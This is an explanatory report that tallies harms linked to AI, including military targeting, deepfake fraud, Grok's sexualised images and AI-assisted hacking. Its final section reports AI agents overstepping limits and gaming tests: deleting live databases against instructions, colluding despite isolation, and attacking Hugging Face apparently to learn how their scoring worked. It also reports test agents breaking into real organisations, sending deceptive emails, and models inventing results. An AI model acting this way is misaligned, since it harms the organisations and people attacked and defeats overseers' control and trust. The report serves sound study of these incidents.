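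The army's commanders also had a plan, weapons and a long record of persecuting the Rohingya before Facebook was common in Myanmar. Facebook may have mattered more by making civilians readier to join or tolerate the attacks. To estimate the effect of ranking, researchers would need Meta's records of who saw which posts and whether those posts reached them through a friend, a page they followed or a recommendation. They could then compare districts where amplification was strong with similar districts where it was weak. Until someone does this, the link between the ranking system and the deaths remains alleged, although there is much better evidence for the platform's wider role.

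### Lavender and the Kargu-2

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender. The system learned the characteristics of known militants and scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

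According to the officers, the army checked a sample by hand, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often bombed targets in their homes, and it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

On these figures, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the army did not attack everyone on the list, so this isn't a count of deaths. The civilian toll may have depended more on the limits commanders set on civilian deaths than on the error rate, because even a perfectly accurate system would not prevent an attack on a correctly identified militant from killing his relatives and neighbours.

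The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts examine each target independently. The consistent accounts of six officers are fairly strong evidence that Lavender existed and influenced targeting, but the officers remain anonymous, and no outside investigator has had access to the system or a list of the strikes that followed from it. Lavender's link to deaths is therefore still an allegation, and the number of those deaths is unknown.

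The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is often cited as the first autonomous weapon to kill someone, but the evidence is much weaker. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had pursued retreating forces during fighting in Libya a year earlier. The panel named the Kargu-2 among weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

The Kargu-2 episode in Libya is evidence mainly that weapons able to operate without a connection to an operator had reached a battlefield by 2020. The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, so the episode adds no confirmed deaths to the toll. The panel also did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets, since they may have been connected to an operator at the time. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack.

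### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 deaths and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and an essay in Lawfare reported at least 175.

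The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and a separate entrance had separated it from the base for years, and the school had its own website, but the main US targeting database still listed the building as a military site. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to withhold a Pentagon investigation into the strike until after the elections, and there was no sign of its release by early December. Most of what is public about its contents comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

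The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's account. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. US planners later had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site and remained highly confident in its old classification. US Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the target.

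The Pentagon used AI through the Maven Smart System, a planning platform built by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven combines satellite images, radar and intercepted communications into one picture, then suggests which units should strike a target and how. Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude, but accounts differ on what Claude did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. No public evidence shows what Claude or any other model produced about the school.

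Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former military officials blame people for feeding outdated information into Maven. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identifies objects only about 60% of the time, but that weakness probably mattered little in this strike because the fatal error was already in the database.

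Maven could still have contributed in two ways. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. People who expect software to catch an error may look less carefully themselves. Maven also let planners prepare a very large number of targets quickly. If they had worked by hand, they might have struck fewer sites on the first day and had more time to examine each one. But a government determined to hit 1,000 targets might have approved them hastily whatever tool it used.

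The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran held the United States responsible. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that the mission found US forces had acted recklessly and had relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site without verifying it properly. That finding applies whether a person or a program first proposed the target.

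The link is therefore graded as alleged. If the Pentagon's report confirms that reliance on Maven contributed, as Bloomberg's sources say it does, the grade should change to contributory. Minab would then be by far the deadliest single event with an established link to a system that included a general-purpose model, though fewer people died there than in the Lion Air crash, which killed 189.

In the Iran war as a whole, US forces used AI heavily to organise intelligence and plan strikes. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was unclear exactly how they used it, and later reporting has only partly clarified this. Critics blame overreliance on AI for other civilian deaths, but no published investigation has traced a particular death to a model's output.

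### The Chinese ship

During the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a mistaken intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN reported the episode on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely,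 discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

The formatting may have mattered as much as the false answer. Officers know that a chatbot's reply could be wrong, but a report in the usual form implies that a trained analyst has checked the evidence. Here, that check apparently failed or never happened.

The episode was a near miss, and one source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding would very likely have caused a serious dispute with China, but a war would have required several more decisions by both governments, so the possible harm ranged from almost nothing to a catastrophe. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Sources said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led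 U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If they are right, other near misses have probably gone unreported.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

One way to measure a system's share of the harm is to count all the harm in every case where the system was a cause. This gives an upper limit without requiring a guess about what would have happened otherwise. But the same method also attributes all of the harm to every other cause. At Minab, all of the deaths could be attributed to the missile, and also to the database and to the order to strike.

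Another way is to count only the harm beyond what would have happened without the system. This comes closest to what people usually want to know about a technology. But like the but-for test, it depends on a guess about which alternative is realistic.

One could also attribute none of the harm to AI, because people made the decisions. The essay in Lawfare takes a similar position on Minab, arguing that the problem was the Defense Department's conduct, not the presence of AI. It cites an example of the same kind of error from before the current tools, an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which US forces killed 10 civilians they had misidentified.

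Robodebt is the easiest case to work through, because the total is well documented and the earlier system provides a comparison. Before automation, staff reviewed about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, according to press reports from the time, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week at its peak. Over the roughly four and a half years that the scheme ran, staff working at the old pace would have reviewed about 90,000 cases. Suppose they had used the same faulty averaging in every one. Those 90,000 people would have received false debts anyway, which leaves:

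433,000 − 90,000 = 343,000

The average debt was about A$4,000, so the extra debt comes to roughly A$1.4 billion.

| What counts | People | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 433,000 | A$1.73 billion |
| Extra harm, if staff had averaged by hand | 343,000 | About A$1.4 billion |
| Extra harm, if staff had checked payslips | Close to 433,000 | Close to A$1.73 billion |
| None, because people decided | 0 | A$0 |

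The first three rows are close together because automation let the government pursue so many people. The estimate would be different if the government had instead hired thousands of staff to apply the averaging rule by hand, but that would have been expensive, and saving money was a large part of the scheme's appeal.

Ministers and officials are to blame, as the last row implies, because they chose averaging, ignored warnings and put the burden of proof on people who often could not meet it. But zero is clearly wrong as a measure of the harm the software caused, since the same officials could not have sent nearly as many false demands without it. They can be fully to blame even though the software multiplied what they could do. The rule would also give odd results elsewhere, since it would attribute no harm to a system whose every output gets a 20-second human approval, however many people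 died.

Facebook's ranking could account for almost any share of the harm in Myanmar. If it caused more than about 3.5% of the 10,000 deaths, its toll would exceed the 346 deaths in the 737 MAX crashes. No existing study establishes whether the true share is above or below that figure.

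## How much damage have fraud, abuse and hacking with AI done?

In 2025 the FBI received reports of $893 million in losses from AI-related crime, mostly from investment fraud. In the best-documented single theft, criminals who impersonated executives on a video call took about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made an estimated 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks. Hackers using AI have also taken data from thousands of organisations. However, no attack with a confirmed AI role is known to have cost as much as NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did more than $10 billion of damage without AI. In all of these AI cases a person used the system on purpose, unlike in breaches by AI agents that acted without instruction.

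### Arup and other deepfake thefts

An employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his suspicions and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million. The money was gone by the time police learned of the fraud on 29 January, and they had made no arrests when they announced the case in early February, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The South China Morning Post reports that Hong Kong police had never seen a fake video conference used in this kind of scheme.

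AI contributed to the theft by making the call convincing. Weak payment controls at Arup probably contributed too, since 15 transfers went out without anyone stopping them.

An earlier theft may have been larger than the one from Arup. In 2021 Forbes reported on a court document in which investigators from the United Arab Emirates described a $35 million fraud. They said a company manager approved the transfers in early 2020 after a call from someone using a cloned voice. That account comes from one legal request, so the evidence is much weaker than for Arup. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people accused of using deepfakes in romance scams that took about $46 million, but that total comes from many victims.

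*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) still used the Arup theft as its example of large-scale deepfake video fraud. This suggests that no larger theft of this kind has become as well known, but companies often don't disclose such losses.

### The FBI's count of AI-related losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first from its Internet Crime Complaint Center to count AI-related losses separately. It records 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of the total, and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

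US businesses reported only about $30 million in AI-related losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a payment. A single theft the size of Arup's would nearly have doubled that figure, so a yearly total is little help in predicting how large the next case could be.

The FBI defines "AI related" very broadly, counting any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence. Shadow AI Watch quotes the FBI as saying that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords they use, and that the true number could be higher. A victim who never realises that a voice or photograph was fake won't mention AI. But the definition can also overcount, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" program might mention AI even if the criminals used none.

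The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraud didn't use AI. The FBI also says that cryptocurrency investment scams, the costliest kind, are largely the work of organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. These groups stole billions of dollars before generative AI was widely available, so some of the AI-related losses would probably have happened without AI.

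Total reported losses did not obviously jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. AI could still have raised losses, because growth might otherwise have slowed further. The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the $893 million can't be compared with an earlier AI-related total.

### Grok's sexualised images

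In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's account to edit real photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Two groups estimated how many such images Grok then posted publicly.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. Grok made them over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, also counted images of men and children, and covered 11 days. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Grok generated 4.6 million images in those 11 days, so that share implies about 3 million sexualised images.

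Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH estimate includes 23,000 images of children. The 23,000 figure is less certain than the total because it is based on only about 100 sampled images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, or about 20% either way, compared with about 1% (30,000 images) for the total. Misclassified images could add a larger error to both estimates.

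The two estimates are fairly close after allowing for their different periods and subjects. They are equivalent to about 8,300 and 11,400 images an hour, averaged over day and night. Both are higher than the earlier estimate of 6,700 an hour, which may have covered a different period or used a narrower definition.

The Grok incident is probably the largest documented case of AI-made sexual abuse by number of images. The link to the system is direct, because Grok both made and posted them. The number of images doesn't show how many real people appeared in them, since one person may appear in hundreds, or how much each person was harmed, which depends on who saw the images and whether they can be removed.

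*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and that Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still producing such images of real people.

People made fake sexual images long before generative AI, but each one took time and some skill. Grok's users made 3 million in 11 days and needed no skill. If a practised editor needed half an hour per image, making that many would take 1.5 million hours, or about 750 years of full-time work.

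### Anthropic's two disclosures in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can carry out programming tasks, in an extortion campaign. The criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The number of victims who paid is not public, but if all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, a third of Arup's loss. The exposure of medical and government records could have done more harm than the payments.

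The second disclosure, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

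Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important decisions, such as which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not of the harm. If the group's human staff were the only limit on its activity, cutting their effort to between a fifth and a tenth would let the same people attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Few attacks succeeded, so being able to attack more targets did not bring a matching number of breaches.

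Neither disclosure gives a figure for financial losses. For GTG-1002, this is partly because the damage from espionage depends on how a government later uses the information, which may never become public.

### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers objected to Anthropic's account. British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of technical evidence, such as the addresses and file signatures that security companies normally publish so that others can look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from AI models than other users do. Others pointed out that Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and benefits when its models appear powerful. AI CERTs notes that independent validation of the campaign is still limited.

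Anthropic also corrected its announcement. It first claimed that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction greatly reduces the reported speed of the attack but doesn't change the number of targets or breaches.

Anthropic's account answers some of the criticism. The company reported that Claude had invented results, which a company interested only in advertising its model would have had reason to leave out. It also said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. But outsiders can't see those exchanges, so the 80% to 90% figure depends entirely on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

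Later evidence weakens the argument that attackers could not have used a model in this way, although it does not confirm the details of GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, in which attackers automated much of the work with AI. Microsoft had independently described part of that operation in July 2026. Google's researchers later reported an AI-run attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours with very little human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

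### The Mexican government breach

In February 2026 the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into several Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute. The attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Gambit said the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents linked to 195 million taxpayer records.

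Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include companies, duplicates or old records, and is not a count of people harmed. The tax authority said it had found no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access. Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts involved. The evidence that Claude was used is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much data was taken, which is still an allegation.

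### The largest attacks of 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. It grades 146 as confirmed, meaning the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that the attackers used AI and has evidence to support this. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers, so most entries rely on a single organisation's account.

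The largest confirmed attack by number of organisations appears in Anthropic's 2026 report. Criminals whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software vendor with Claude's help and took data from thousands of its customers. The same report covers several other thefts:

- Attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom.
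- At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic does not say that they copied all of them.
- The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Anthropic doesn't give the financial cost of any of these cases. It warns that they are the most notable it found and not typical misuse.

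Some attacks that autumn may have been larger, but AI's role in them is less clear. On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The theft came during a month of breaches that security companies blamed largely on AI tools, but that timing is not evidence that the thieves used AI. The theft was more than 200 times the size of Arup's, so it would become the largest AI-assisted theft if an investigation established that they did.

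Reuters surveyed 16 breach-response, technology and insurance companies, and most reported a sharp increase in attacks in October 2026. Many estimated that attacks were 30% to 100% above the level in October 2025 or the rest of 2026, and some said they had tripled. These companies can usually count attacks more easily than they can tell whether attackers used AI. They also sell protection against such attacks, so their explanation for the increase needs checking.

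Official figures from Japan are evidence of the increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reports that companies told the country's privacy regulator of 2,094 data breaches between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, more than twice Japan's population, so the total counts many people more than once. One attack on a cloud provider can also be counted many times, because each affected customer may report it. AI is thought to have helped in many of the breaches, but the figures don't separate those from the rest.

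A breach of an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the office that coordinates US intelligence drew attention in November. The attackers allegedly used an AI tool called ARTEX, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). The damage is unknown.

### Comparison with attacks made without AI

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world within hours and made their computers unusable, stopping work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The estimate includes recovery costs and lost business, so it is broader than a sum of stolen money.

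The table compares the largest AI-assisted case in several categories with an attack in which AI played no known part.

| Type of harm | With AI | Without known use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking companies into payments | Arup, $25.6 million | Fake invoices to Facebook and Google, over $100 million (2013–2015) |
| Theft of cryptocurrency | No confirmed case of comparable size | Bybit exchange, $1.5 billion (2025) |
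| Organisations losing data in one campaign | Thousands of a software vendor's customers (2026) | Users of the MOVEit file-transfer program, over 2,500 organisations (2023) |
| Records exposed | Mexican tax records, 195 million (disputed) | Yahoo, 3 billion accounts (2013) |
| Destruction and disruption | No confirmed case of comparable size | NotPetya, over $10 billion (2017) |

In at least four of the five rows, the largest known harm came from attacks that didn't use AI. The figures in the organisations row are too close to rank because Anthropic gives no exact number. NotPetya's damage was about 390 times Arup's loss and 11 times the full year of AI-related losses in the FBI report.

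This comparison is biased because criminals had decades to produce the cases in the right-hand column, while capable AI tools have been widely available for only a few years. Investigators may also miss AI use, so some recent attacks in the right-hand column could belong in the left. But NotPetya and the Yahoo breach happened before such tools existed, so cyberattacks can do very large harm without AI.

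### Speed, number of victims and skill

Attackers who use AI can work very quickly, but speed alone is weak evidence of what AI added, because attacks without AI agents have also been fast. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that criminal groups in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from their first entry to other computers, mostly without AI agents. The NotPetya malware spread even faster because it copied itself from one machine to the next.

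The number of victims is easier to interpret when a task normally needs human attention for each one. Self-copying software can damage a thousand companies in the same way, but extortion often involves searching each company's files for valuable data, and models can do much of that searching. Fraud also requires a conversation with every victim, and the FBI describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly. AI therefore probably adds more to extortion and fraud than to destructive attacks, although no study has measured how many additional victims there have been.

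AI is also doing more of the attack work itself. *AI Hacking Incidents* found that AI did some of this work in 79 of the 177 cases it recorded for 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and none of 27 in 2024. In the other cases, attackers may have used AI only for tasks such as writing messages. CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which Williams and Scurrell cite, covers attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include many attacks carried out by ordinary means.

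The strongest evidence that AI has made a difference concerns how much skill hacking requires. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who sold ransomware made with AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws unknown to a product's maker, in one month. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together rather than for their technical skill.

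These examples come from one company's users. Unskilled criminals could already buy stolen passwords or rent ransomware before AI, but the ability of individuals to run campaigns against many victims at once seems new. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. None of the individuals and small groups in its report is known to have attempted destruction on the scale of NotPetya. Most of the criminals wanted data to sell or to use for extortion, and extortionists usually need their victims to stay in business long enough to pay.

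## What damage have AI agents done without being told to?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps. As of early December, this was the largest publicly known attack that agents had begun on their own, but they took only a limited amount of data. Other agents have deleted companies' databases during ordinary work or broken into real organisations during tests. Nobody is known to have died as a result of these incidents, and none of the victims is known to have published a figure for its losses.

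In these newer cases, a person set a legitimate task and the model itself chose the harmful step. Knight Capital's software, by contrast, followed rules that programmers had written, and in the frauds and hacking campaigns a person wanted the harm. The difference is less clear in security tests, because the testers had told the models to break into something, though not to attack real organisations.

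### Deletions during ordinary work

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that rental companies lost reservations, and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

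PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Its founder, Jer Crane, rebuilt later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, according to Jacobs' *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Jacobs treats the records from those three months as permanently lost, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion. If so, the main harm was a weekend of disruption and many hours of manual work.

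Crane put more of the blame on PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, than on the model. Railway let a single command erase the data without confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place. The agent deleted the data, but Railway's design made the loss much larger. Press reports quoted the agent's later statement that it had guessed instead of checking. That statement is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour even when the explanation is false.

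In a similar case in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. In the same month, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed a user's files while trying to move them to a new folder.

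Some owners have not recovered all their data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes how Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database it had mistaken for a test copy, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. This may be the most expensive of the deletions if the report is accurate, but the agent's role is still only alleged.

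An agent can also do damage through bad advice. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a March 2026 incident in which Meta's in-house agent answered a question on an internal forum without approval from the employee using the agent. Another employee followed the incorrect answer, which gave engineers access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not permitted to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data. The agent contributed to the exposure indirectly, since a person made the change.

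These cases are only a sample. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data protection, and its count alone doesn't give a failure rate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic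 scoring worked.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including a 731 MB file from one user's account. They altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

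*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The apparent lack of tampering greatly limited the harm, because other developers download those files and use them in their own products.

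Neither company has published what the incident cost. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in its investigation, but that was only a small part of the response. Both companies had to rebuild compromised systems, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It had missed earlier signs. Agents had obtained unauthorised internet access by 26 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to a test in which agents were misbehaving, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

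The estimate of the damage relies largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face reported. METR examined how the agents behaved but did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could redact private information from METR's report. Still, OpenAI listed more items taken by the agents than Hugging Face did in its first announcement, so it did not simply repeat the smaller estimate.

### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

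OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations while trying to solve exercises. Anthropic believed the models had no internet access, but they did. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and gave more detail on the others.

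| Model | Organisation or system reached | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems | Unauthorised access, with few confirmed details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took user data in bulk and credentials, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package | Stole a security company's credentials and used them to enter its database |
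| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Unauthorised access, then stopped |

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later, on 24 July. The fourth happened in January and went undiscovered until August. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the model read stored passwords and personal data and changed account settings, but this needs confirmation because OffSeq collects other organisations' reports.

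Anthropic tried to contact the first three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the breach, so victims' reports would have missed at least these two cases. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work, using Claude to review those flagged in the first stage, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. An earlier search had missed the January case. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

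Anthropic has also become less confident in its first explanation, given in July, that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that they were attacking real systems, and had continued with their tasks even when this could cause harm.

### Incidents involving public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a security challenge. It found that the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*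 (2026).

The attempts took place between 25 and 28 July. They failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then worked with GitHub to remove the material the agents had left behind. The people the agents had contacted still had to deal with false identities and, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, malicious files.

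An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign that the agent accessed patient records.

In a breach under investigation in Spain, an AI agent allegedly gained access to personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). It is unclear whether a person directed the agent. If someone did, the case belongs with hacking by people.

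### Small losses and wide access

The known damage is small, whether measured in deaths or money. If the attack on Hugging Face cost $10 million to investigate and repair (a figure chosen only for illustration), that would be about 2% of Knight Capital's loss.

Some evidence suggests that such incidents will remain small. The agents in the tests were pursuing narrow goals, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to do anything beyond solving the exercises. The models also ran without some of the safeguards in the public versions. In ordinary work, good backups can limit the harm from a deleted database to a few hours of inconvenience.

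But the agents could have done much more damage with the access they gained. Those in Hugging Face's systems could probably have destroyed data or disrupted services if doing so had seemed useful for their task. Chance also helped determine who the victims were, and they could have included a hospital or a payment company. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as a fictional one, and Mythos 5's package ran on whatever systems installed it.

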